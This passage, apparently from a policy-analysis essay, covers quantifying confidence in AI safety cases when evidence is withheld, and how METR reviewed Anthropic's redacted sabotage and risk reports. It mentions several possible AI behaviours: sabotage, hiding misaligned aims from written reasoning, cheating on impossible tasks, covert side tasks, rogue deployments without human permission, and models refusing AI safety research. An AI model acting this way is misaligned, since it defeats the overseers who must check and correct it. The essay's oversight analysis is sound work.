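These limits, the Fréchet bounds, hold however the claims are related. The upper limit is the probability of the least likely claim, since the claims can't all be true unless that one is. The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the doubts, or 0 if the doubts add up to more than 1, where the doubt about a claim with probability p is 1 − p. The doubts are added because, in the worst case, no two claims fail together, and the probability that at least one fails is then the sum of their doubts.

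Take three public claims at 0.98 each and a fourth claim in a restricted module:

| Probability of the hidden claim | Lowest for all four | Highest for all four | If the claims are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0 | 0.98 | 0 to 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

If the fourth claim is unknown, even excellent public evidence sets no minimum on confidence in the overall case. If an evaluator with access can vouch for 0.90 confidence in that claim, the range for the overall case narrows to between 0.84 and 0.90. The remaining width comes from small doubts about the public claims.

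The upper limit is useful to outsiders because nothing in a closed module can raise it. If one of the public claims warrants only 0.60 confidence, the whole argument can't warrant more, and the reader can reject it without asking for access to the module.

Relying on several restricted claims instead of one can further lower confidence in the top goal. In the misuse example, the top goal needs five restricted claims. If an evaluator assigned each a probability of 0.90 and everything else were certain, confidence in the top goal would be between 0.50 and 0.90, or 0.59 if the five claims were independent. Merging them into one claim wouldn't help, because the merged claim would be true only if all five were.

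Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this kind of arithmetic to a small part of a template for a cyber misuse safety case. The claim was that the developer would notice a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days, and seven components needed a probability. With illustrative figures, adding the doubts gave a confidence of 0, while multiplying the probabilities gave about 0.2. To reach 95%, each component would need a probability of about 99.3%. They expect that to be extremely difficult for any of the claims, and a full safety case has many more claims.

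Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example. The developer has to detect the attack within a day, revise its safety case within five days and take the model offline within one more. The illustrative confidences for these steps are 48%, 81% and 56%. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying them is exact here and gives a total of 22%. If the developer restricts the argument about detection because publishing it would help attackers stay unnoticed, an outsider who can see the other two steps still knows that the total can't exceed 45%, even if detection is perfect.

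In these calculations, every extra claim that carries any doubt lowers the result, so a more thorough safety case tends to score worse. A developer that lists ten claims from a restricted module could look less safe than one that lists a single vague claim, so readers shouldn't rank developers by these results.

### When one line of argument is enough

When a claim has two lines of support and either would be enough alone, the probability that at least one holds is no lower than that of the stronger line. If the public line deserves 0.90 confidence, the claim deserves at least 0.90, however weak the hidden line is. If the hidden line deserves 0.80 and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so confidence rises to 0.98. Outsiders usually can't check independence, so they should rely on the 0.90.

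This floor protects readers against weak hidden support, but not against hidden evidence that counts against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a claim only when both lines are sound, and reject the idea that a reader who dislikes one line can use the other. They have a point, because hidden evidence may also undermine the public line. If the restricted tests found an attack that takes 20 hours, then 0.90 was too high for a public line arguing that attacks take 100 hours, and anyone with access would have to lower it.

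In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. But the assessors are only 90% confident that the two methods are different enough, and multiplying by that 90% gives 89.5%, which is less than testing gives alone. This reduction makes sense only if the claim needs both methods; if testing alone would be enough, the reader can still be 95% confident in the claim.

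Wherever they can, developers should use restricted evidence only to supplement public evidence that is strong enough to stand alone. For the claim about attackers' hours, a developer might pay outsiders to attack the safeguards with harmless stand-in requests that the assistant is instructed to refuse, and publish how long the attacks took. Many misuse claims will lack public evidence this strong, because getting the assistant to answer a stand-in may be easier or harder than getting it to answer a real request. The safety case then depends on the hidden claim, so an independent evaluator should read that claim's module first.

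### What withholding reveals

Readers can learn something from the developer's choice to withhold the evidence, even though the hidden probability could so far be anything. Economists have studied the same problem in markets. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a low lifetime cost. A sensible customer wonders about the charts the salesman didn't show.

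Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the classic result in separate papers in 1981. Suppose sellers have goods ranging in quality from 1 to 10, and each can prove the quality at no cost. The seller with a 10 proves it, to avoid being taken for average. Buyers now know that a silent seller has at most a 9, so the seller with a 9 proves it too, and so on down the scale until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this unravelling. In the words of *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, the buyer interprets an omission "in the most pessimistic way".

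Unravelling stops if silence can have an innocent explanation. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, made famous the case where some sellers have no information to disclose and can't prove it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with sufficiently bad news then stay silent too, and buyers can't tell them from the uninformed sellers. Disclosure may also do harm in itself, which Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, used to explain why managers disclose selectively. This second case is closer to that of safety evidence, because publishing a good result may still help an attacker.

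To estimate how likely a withheld result is to be good, suppose that 80 of every 100 test results are good. The developer withholds all 20 bad ones, and withholds a good one only if it is sensitive.

| Share of good results that are sensitive | Good results withheld | Bad results withheld | Probability that a withheld result is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Half | 40 | 20 | 0.67 |
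| A tenth | 8 | 20 | 0.29 |
| None | 0 | 20 | 0 |

If a developer withholds every bad result and only the sensitive good ones, the probability that a withheld result is good is gs / (gs + 1 − g), where *g* is the share of results that are good and *s* is the share of good results that are sensitive. Withholding a result can therefore be mildly worrying or damning, depending on how often good results of that kind are sensitive. Transcripts of successful jailbreaks are nearly always sensitive, so their absence means little. Whether the system passed is seldom sensitive, so a developer that withholds this deserves much more suspicion.

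Confidence in the hidden claim directly affects the bounds on overall confidence. With three public claims at 0.98 each, overall confidence is between 0.61 and 0.67 if the hidden claim is at 0.67, and between 0.23 and 0.29 if it is at 0.29.

A restricted reference is better than silence because the developer makes a specific claim. How much that claim should reassure readers depends on who could expose it if it were false. If an independent evaluator can open the module and publish a contradiction, a developer with bad results has a reason not to make the claim. Without that check, developers can make the same claim whether their results are good or bad.

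### Withholding by a rule fixed in advance

Withholding a result can suggest that it is bad. Developers can avoid this by deciding what to withhold before they know the results. Suppose that 80 of 100 planned tests will give good results on average, and the developer chooses 50 tests to withhold by type. If good and bad results are equally likely to be withheld, the 50 will include 40 good results and 10 bad ones on average. A withheld result then has a 0.80 probability of being good, the same as if the reader didn't know it was withheld.

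The wording of the rule affects which results are withheld. Under the rule "We withhold whatever would help an attacker," bad results are more likely to be withheld than good ones, because a successful attack helps attackers more than a failed one does. If all the bad results and half of the good ones would help them, the probability is back at 0.67, even though the developer has been honest. A better rule is "We withhold all records of the red-team tests, whatever they show."

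Developers can still undermine a good disclosure rule. They might choose it after a trial run has shown them what to expect, so they should publish it and the list of planned tests before any testing starts. They might also make an exception to publish a flattering result, which would give readers good reason to be suspicious of everything that stayed hidden.

Even a perfect rule adds no evidence. The reader still has only the 0.80, which has to come from other evidence, such as the developer's record on tests it published.

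### Confidence arguments and assurance claim points

Confidence can be expressed in arguments as well as numbers. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed writing two linked arguments: a safety argument, which covers the hazards and how the engineers have controlled them, and a confidence argument, which gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. They thought mixing the two produced long, rambling documents in which weaknesses were easy to miss.

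A confidence argument attaches to the safety argument at assurance claim points, which engineers draw as small black squares on the links of a GSN diagram. Each point marks one of three kinds of assertion: that the lower claims are enough to support the upper one, that an item of context is the right one, or that an item of evidence supports its claim. At each point the author gives grounds for the assertion, identifies the remaining gaps in knowledge ("assurance deficits"), and argues that those gaps are acceptable.

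Hawkins and colleagues also separate the trustworthiness of evidence and context from their appropriateness. Their example is an insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a design document. The word processor might have corrupted the document, making it untrustworthy. If a patient had altered the pump, even a flawless document would be inappropriate because it would describe a different device.

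The separation suits restricted modules well. SCSC added assurance claim points to version 3 of the GSN standard and lets authors keep a confidence argument in a separate module, whose name appears beside the square. A developer could therefore publish the squares and restrict only some of the arguments behind them. For the misuse example, the division might look like this:

| Part of the confidence argument | Example | Could it be public? |
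|---|---|---|
| Why the lower claims are enough | Why the claims beneath Barrier would establish it | Yes, since the claims are already public |
| Why the context is right | Why $30,000 is a realistic limit for a novice | Usually, unless it relies on secret intelligence |
| Why the evidence is appropriate | Why timed attacks by testers show what a novice would need | Yes |
| Why the evidence is trustworthy | How staff recorded the times and prevented missing entries | The procedure, but not the records |
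| Remaining gaps | Types of attack that nobody tried | In general terms |
| Why the gaps are acceptable | Why an untested attack would probably be slow | The conclusion, and sometimes the reasons |

The argument that evidence is appropriate is easier to publish than the argument that it is trustworthy. It is probably also the argument outsiders can contribute to most. Hawkins and colleagues note that the integrity of evidence is generally easier to argue than its appropriateness. Critics who have never seen the logs can still explain why timed attacks by paid testers might not predict what a determined novice would do.

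To an outsider, a whole restricted module is an assurance deficit. Hawkins and colleagues call such gaps "blind spots" and suggest arguing that a gap is acceptable either because it is unlikely to contain significant counter-evidence or because the rest of the argument isn't sensitive to it. The inference from withholding bears on the first argument, and the probability bounds bear on the second.

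They also warn that a large safety case may have too many assertions for each to get its own confidence argument. They would start with the assertions that matter most for reducing risk. A developer choosing what to explain publicly could use the same order.

### Belief and plausibility

A single probability can't show how much of the evidence an assessor has seen. Someone who has read a balanced set of evidence and someone who has read nothing might both say 0.5. Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, distinguishes these cases by letting an assessor leave some belief uncommitted between a claim and its negation.

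The assessor divides a total of 1 among "true", "false" and "could be either" for a claim that is either true or false. *Belief* in the claim is the share given to "true". *Plausibility* is that share plus the share given to "could be either".

| Assessor of the restricted claim | True | False | Either | Belief to plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no information | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
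| Evaluator who read a summary | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| Evaluator who read the logs | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 to 0.95 |

If the argument needs this claim as well as three public claims that each have a confidence of 0.98, the second assessor's interval puts total confidence between 0.54 and 0.90, and the third's puts it between 0.79 and 0.95. An evaluator who publishes both ends shows readers how much of the remaining doubt comes from limited access.

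The theory is less helpful for merging assessors' opinions. Its standard method, Dempster's rule, discards the combinations on which the assessors conflict and scales up the rest. Suppose two evaluators disagree about which of three safeguards is weakest. The first assigns a belief of 0.99 to the classifier and 0.01 to the identity checks, and the second assigns 0.99 to the account bans and 0.01 to the identity checks. The identity checks are then certainly the weakest under Dempster's rule, although both evaluators thought this almost impossible.

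Bloomfield and Rushby point out that researchers have proposed many replacement rules without settling on one, and they see no value in the theory for their own method. A developer doesn't need a rule for combining opinions if it only wants to report how uncertain an evaluator is. If two evaluators disagree, it can publish both intervals.

### The case against the numbers

The most thorough criticism is Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). The two NASA researchers examined twelve published techniques, half of them based on Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, and found counterexamples to nine. They could not replicate a worked example for two of the others.

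In one counterexample, Graydon and Holloway consider a system with 21 hazards. The evidence for 20 of them is good, and the calculated support for the safety claim is 0.80. They then replace the evidence about one hazard with results that strongly suggest the hazard remains. The support falls only to 0.77, which would still be acceptable, because the good evidence outweighs the bad. When they relabel 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knows about it, the support falls to 0.08.

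With another technique, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system is safe only from 89% to 86%.

With restricted modules, a developer could easily abuse such techniques by dividing its public evidence into so many small successes that one hidden failure would hardly affect the total.

Graydon and Holloway also object that nobody has a trustworthy source of figures for how strongly a given type of evidence supports a given type of claim, so the figures come from expert judgement. Some techniques assume that items of evidence are independent, but often they aren't, as when the same test is counted in two modules. The empirical support that Graydon and Holloway found was thin, consisting of an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway worry that people will trust a numerical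 assessment more than an equally uncertain one in words.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words mislead people too. Their example is the phrase "fair chance", which officials understood in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on risk figures while engineers had serious concerns about the seals.

Their main defence is that assessors should check the logic and resolve every serious doubt before calculating anything. A claim with terrible evidence would fail that check and be left out of the calculation. This is a good answer for evaluators who can read everything, but outsiders can't check the logic inside a restricted module, so they would be attaching numbers to an argument that may be unsound.

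The Fréchet bounds avoid some of these faults. They don't assume independence, and if 21 claims are all necessary and one deserves a confidence of only 0.05, overall confidence can't exceed 0.05, however strong the other 20 are. But the bounds depend on the accuracy of the figures used to calculate them, and they are often too wide to support a conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding up doubts as the main method, because it gives very low results almost regardless of how the argument is built. They keep it for special cases and as a sign of where to investigate further.

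### Finding the module that matters most

The numbers are best used to decide where to investigate. A slide deck from NCC Group (2024), a security company, describes the purpose of such calculations as exploring assessments and trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". An evaluator who has time to read only one restricted module can use the bounds to choose which one.

Suppose a top claim requires three lower claims. The first is public and warrants 0.98 confidence. The second rests entirely on restricted module X. The third has a public line of support that warrants 0.90 confidence and would be enough alone, with restricted module Y as a second line. Suppose also that whichever module the evaluator opens turns out to warrant 0.95 confidence.

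| Modules read | Lowest for the top claim | Highest for the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.98 |
| Y only | 0 | 0.98 |
| X only | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Reading X is the better first choice because it almost settles the question, while reading Y alone changes nothing. This ranking would be the same if the modules warranted 0.80 confidence, so the evaluator doesn't need precise figures to choose between them. If the evaluator suspects that Y contains counter-evidence, however, that would be a reason to read Y first.

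Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest a similar way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. They consider how likely each defeater is to prove correct, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. The same criteria work for restricted modules if the work of resolving a defeater includes the effort of obtaining access.

The evaluator also needs to know how much confidence is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk that allows for the argument being wrong:

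R = P × R_right + (1 − P) × R_wrong

*P* is the confidence in the argument, and the other two terms are the risk if it is right and the risk if it is wrong. In the misuse example, the expected number of successful attacks per year is 0.05 if the developer's estimate is right and 0.50 if the safeguards do nothing. With 90% confidence, the overall figure is 0.095, which is above the threshold of 0.08. The developer would need about 93% confidence to meet the threshold. If the worst realistic mistake only raised the figure to 0.15, 70% would be enough. Outsiders can't do this calculation, because they can learn from the public layer only that the estimate is below 0.08. An evaluator with access can do it and publish both the confidence required for the decision and the confidence supported by the evidence.

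## Redacted AI risk reports and what their reviewers found

Evaluators with access to the withheld text have published their judgements of several AI risk reports that the public could read only in part. Most of these reports come from Anthropic, which removes sensitive passages before publication and shows the full text to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The reports are ordinary prose with marked redactions, so they test how far redaction can go without restricted modules.

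### The pilot report and METR's four criteria

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the risk that its model Claude Opus 4, acting on its own initiative, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report concludes that this risk is very low but not completely negligible. It avoids the term "safety case" because it describes the existing level of risk and doesn't argue that the company has reached a level set in advance. But its structure is similar to that of a safety case, with the conclusion supported by three general claims about the model and an analysis of nine pathways to sabotage.

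Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions and asked it to comment publicly on both the argument and the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the cuts by four criteria:

| Criterion | Question for the reviewer | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove, and how much? | Fairly small passages on filtering training data, training methods, differences between models and the status of internal research |
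| Justification | Are the stated reasons right? | Yes: preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information |
| Balance | Do the cuts weigh the company's interests reasonably against the public's interest in transparency? | Yes |
| Materiality | Do any of the cuts affect the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report? | Two groups of cuts were material to its assessment |

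Anthropic marked every redaction where it occurred. METR confirmed this, which gave readers some assurance that unmarked paragraphs were complete. Readers could not check this themselves because doing so requires both the redacted and unredacted versions.

The material redactions removed information that Anthropic had used to rule out a dramatic jump in capability from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, and to compare Opus 4 with its successor, Opus 4.1. This information included an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", the amount of computation that would give the same performance if training methods had not improved. METR needed the redacted information to conclude that Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, which was the report's first general claim, and that the report's findings also apply to Opus 4.1.

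METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details, but recommended a public summary. The final report therefore discloses that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, along with some details about the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Readers still can't see the estimate, but they know that it exists and who has read it, and they can learn from METR's review which claims depend on it. This is most of what a restricted reference should tell them, and Anthropic added the disclosure only because a reviewer had asked which redactions mattered. METR also disclosed that it could not directly verify the estimate, which readers could not have learned from the report alone.

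The materiality criterion is worded too narrowly. It refers to the reviewer's *disagreements*, but METR agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.1 on the basis of redacted information. Read literally, the criterion would not cover evidence that persuaded the reviewer, although the public can't check that evidence either. METR sensibly went further and reported the cuts that were material to its assessment as a whole.

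### Evidence that was never in the report

METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in ways that would make its written reasoning misleading. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

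This answer contributed to one of METR's three remaining significant objections, that the model might have learned to leave misaligned aims out of its written reasoning. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, although Anthropic later discussed the pressure publicly in a document about another model. The answers did not count as redactions because they had never been part of the report. A reviewer can therefore list every material redaction and still leave out evidence that affected its judgement.

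The gap was wider in the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March, counts five redacted passages, each with a footnote giving the reason. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR accepted all five redactions, but said that one passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but not intellectual property, and that the safety label should also have mentioned operational security. METR also thought that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside.

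Meanwhile Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions in private. METR did not review whether each of those answers belonged in the report, but it marked the places where they had changed its mind. In three places it dropped an objection:

- Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR wanted to know why. Anthropic explained privately, and METR dropped the objection without publishing the explanation.
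- METR wanted evidence about whether the model reasons openly when it decides to cheat on an impossible task. Anthropic told it that the model generally does.
- Anthropic had dismissed one test because it had not drawn out the model's full ability, and had left out the score. It told METR that the score was low.

For the third of these, Anthropic then added information to a revised report. For the first, outsiders know that METR is satisfied but don't know why.

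A developer's private answers to reviewers can also create doubts. Anthropic told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

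The revised report, dated 3 March, still had five redactions. Anthropic's changes let METR remove two significant objections, six minor ones and the objection about the missing score. In its review of that version, METR changed its verdict on the claim that Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals from "mostly agree" to "agree". Readers could not have seen this improvement from the number of redactions, because Anthropic had changed the public argument and left the redactions as they were.

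Differences between models were again partly hidden. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that it would probably behave well. METR disagreed, partly because of private information from Anthropic about changes in scale and training. METR reworded this part of its review to reveal less, which was the only change that Anthropic's confidentiality check required. Outsiders can see that the two disagree but can't judge who is right.

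### A section with nothing to redact

One section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered the risk that AI could take over research and development in fields such as AI itself, so that dangerous technology arrives too quickly to control. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to assess. But the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring of the pace of research and a survey of 16 employees. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

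The survey was the main support for the claim that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic followed up with them. Private correspondence showed that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR therefore proposed a more accurate summary, in which one participant had not answered directly and the other fifteen put the chance below 50%.

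The lowest answer that participants could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. METR learned this from the questionnaire. It agreed that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish that conclusion. METR relied mainly on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without credible reports of such automation.

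A reader who counted redactions would have rated this section fully open. If Anthropic had written it with a public layer, the survey would have been evidence in a restricted module, and the public entry would have had to state the type and amount of that evidence. Outsiders who knew the exact question and that there were 16 participants could have raised the objection about the 50% themselves. Publishing the question would have given little help to a competitor or an attacker.

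### Anthropic's rules on redaction

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months and aims to keep redactions to a minimum. It lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for redacting, but doesn't limit itself to these.

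Version 3.4 added a rule that Anthropic must disclose the existence of each redaction. The company only "aims" to give a brief justification, which it warns will often be very general. Neither rule requires it to state which claim the missing passage supports.

Outside review becomes compulsory when two conditions are both met:

1. The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
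2. The report is "significantly redacted", meaning that the cuts omit information important to the overall level of risk, so that a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions".

The second condition is a good test because it depends on what the reader can conclude, not on how much text is missing, so redacting one number could meet it while redacting twenty pages of training details might not. But the company's responsible scaling officer, its chief executive, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (which elects most of the board) apply the test, and any one of them can decide that a report meets the condition. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version hides too much. Before version 3.4, Anthropic promised to share the unredacted report with all staff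 who had regular clearance.

The first condition leaves a larger gap because the rule doesn't apply until Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, however heavily the company redacts a report. Evidence for that conclusion may also be redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any other time, and Anthropic has often sought reviews that the rule didn't require.

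In a compulsory review, the reviewer receives the report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect the company's legal rights. The reviewer must assess the redactions by METR's four criteria and may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of the company. Version 3.4 also clarifies that Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers, as long as at least one reads each section. This could leave nobody outside the company able to check evidence shared by two sections or notice conflicts between their assumptions.

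Anthropic introduced Risk Reports when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy research group GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### Four companies and one summary statement

METR also wrote its own risk report, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust.

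METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. In the redaction summary statement at the start of the public report, METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

Readers can learn from METR's statement whether anything important is missing, but they need marks in the text, like Anthropic's, to see where the less important cuts were. The marks alone don't show whether a cut matters, so readers need both, and the two are easy to combine.

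METR is unusually frank about the limits of the arrangement. The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions, which it calls a subjective judgement. Companies removed some interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not mark those cuts. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

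Companies could also leave the project unannounced at any point before they approved the use of their information. The public therefore can't tell whether only four companies took part or a fifth withdrew after seeing its private report. Such a withdrawal is less visible than a redaction and resembles silently omitting a whole company. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the remaining ones will look better than the industry as a whole. METR could fix this by publishing the number of companies that start each round, even without their names.

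OpenAI's practice is visible mainly through METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. When a reader asked about the redactions, METR's Sato listed them in an online comment: details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None had affected METR's conclusions. The list took three lines and revealed nothing sensitive, so the evaluation could have included it from the start.

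### When most of the evidence is withheld

By autumn 2026 METR had access to much more information, but a smaller share of it was public. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators would instead study the information and share their evidence and conclusions.

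The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but readers who doubt this estimate can't redo it.

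Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It may have wanted to protect trade secrets, to avoid speeding up dangerous progress elsewhere, or both. Readers would judge these reasons differently, so separate codes for safety and commercial reasons would have been useful.

METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It promised that the table or the text described every redaction important to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. With most of the evidence missing, METR had started to write something like restricted references.

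METR's deeper access let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

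The public sentence may be true, but it sounds more certain than the private text. The difference matters because a doubling of the rate of AI progress is part of the threshold that can make outside review required. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. A redaction mark would have shown readers that words were missing, but not that those words weakened the public sentence.

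### Which claims readers can trace to withheld material

| Document | How readers learn that material is missing | Can they trace it to a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Marks in the text | Partly from the position of the mark; METR names the claims that depend on the material cuts |
| Opus 4.6 report, February 2026 | Five footnotes with reasons | Partly from their position; for private answers, only where METR mentions them |
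| Automated research section, February 2026 | Mentions of unpublished evidence | Yes for the survey, but without the wording of the question |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | One summary statement, and notes on important cuts | Only for cuts that METR thought highly relevant |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | A summary, a table and descriptions in the text | For the important cuts, as far as METR could describe them |

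Readers can trace withheld material best when a report numbers its claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its misalignment argument into eight claims, some with subclaims. Claim 3.3, for example, is that the training processes for these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden misalignment throughout the model's behaviour. A reader who found a redaction there would know it affected Claim 3. But the numbering can't show whether a passage redacted under one claim also supports another, as the effective compute estimate did in the pilot report, whereas a module interface would list both uses.

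### The case for marked redaction

Marked redaction takes little work, and most of the evidence from 2025 and early 2026 suggests that it worked. METR found that the redactions in two sabotage reports were few, correctly marked and mostly unimportant. The one serious gap needed only a short public summary. Writing interfaces and contracts for five passages would have taken a lot of effort for little gain.

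METR's main objections also concerned reasoning that everyone could read. For example, it doubted that tests of the model's behaviour mean much if the model can tell that it is being tested. Modules would not have improved that argument, and might have slowed its improvement. Anthropic was revising the pilot report throughout the review, and METR's objections fell from 6 significant and 17 minor in an earlier draft of its review to 3 and 9 in the published one. Authors who have to settle module boundaries early may hesitate to change the structure after a reviewer finds a fault.

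Modules wouldn't remove the need for a reviewer either, because a developer can leave an awkward answer out of a module as easily as out of a report. METR found the misreported survey and the softened estimate by reading private documents, and it would have needed the same access to check a module.

### The case for modules

Redaction can only mark text that somebody wrote and then removed, so it could not mark the checklist answers, the private correspondence or the survey, which were outside the text. A module's author, unlike someone redacting prose, has to list the evidence and assumptions each claim relies on, wherever they are, and a reviewer can object if one is missing from the list.

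Modules also give reviewers a rule to apply when the public and private wording differ, because an away goal must match its original exactly. If "not yet by a factor of 2" had been an away goal, Anthropic would have had to argue privately for that exact wording and state the qualification in the goal or its context. METR could then have reported a broken rule instead of suggesting that a different phrase would have been more informative.

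The advantage grows with the amount withheld. Readers can still follow a long argument with five gaps, but if most of the important evidence is missing, they need to know what each missing part was for. METR supplied this information itself in November, after the fact and subject to Anthropic's right to redact it.

No developer in these examples tried modules, so the comparison is partly speculative. The evidence supports using redaction and modules for different amounts of secrecy. For a few immaterial passages, numbered claims and marked cuts with reasons are enough, provided that a reviewer confirms the marks are complete. Once a cut is material to a claim, the developer should move that claim's support into a restricted module and publish a reference to it. For the pilot report, the reference could have been this short:

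> "Opus 4 is not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claim 1 depends on this. The support includes an estimate of effective compute, which we withhold for commercial reasons. METR has read the estimate but could not verify it directly."

Anthropic's definition of "significantly redacted" could set the latest point at which a developer restructures its argument. If readers of the public version can't meaningfully assess the conclusion, the developer should restructure the argument as well as send it to a reviewer, even if the model hasn't crossed a capability threshold.
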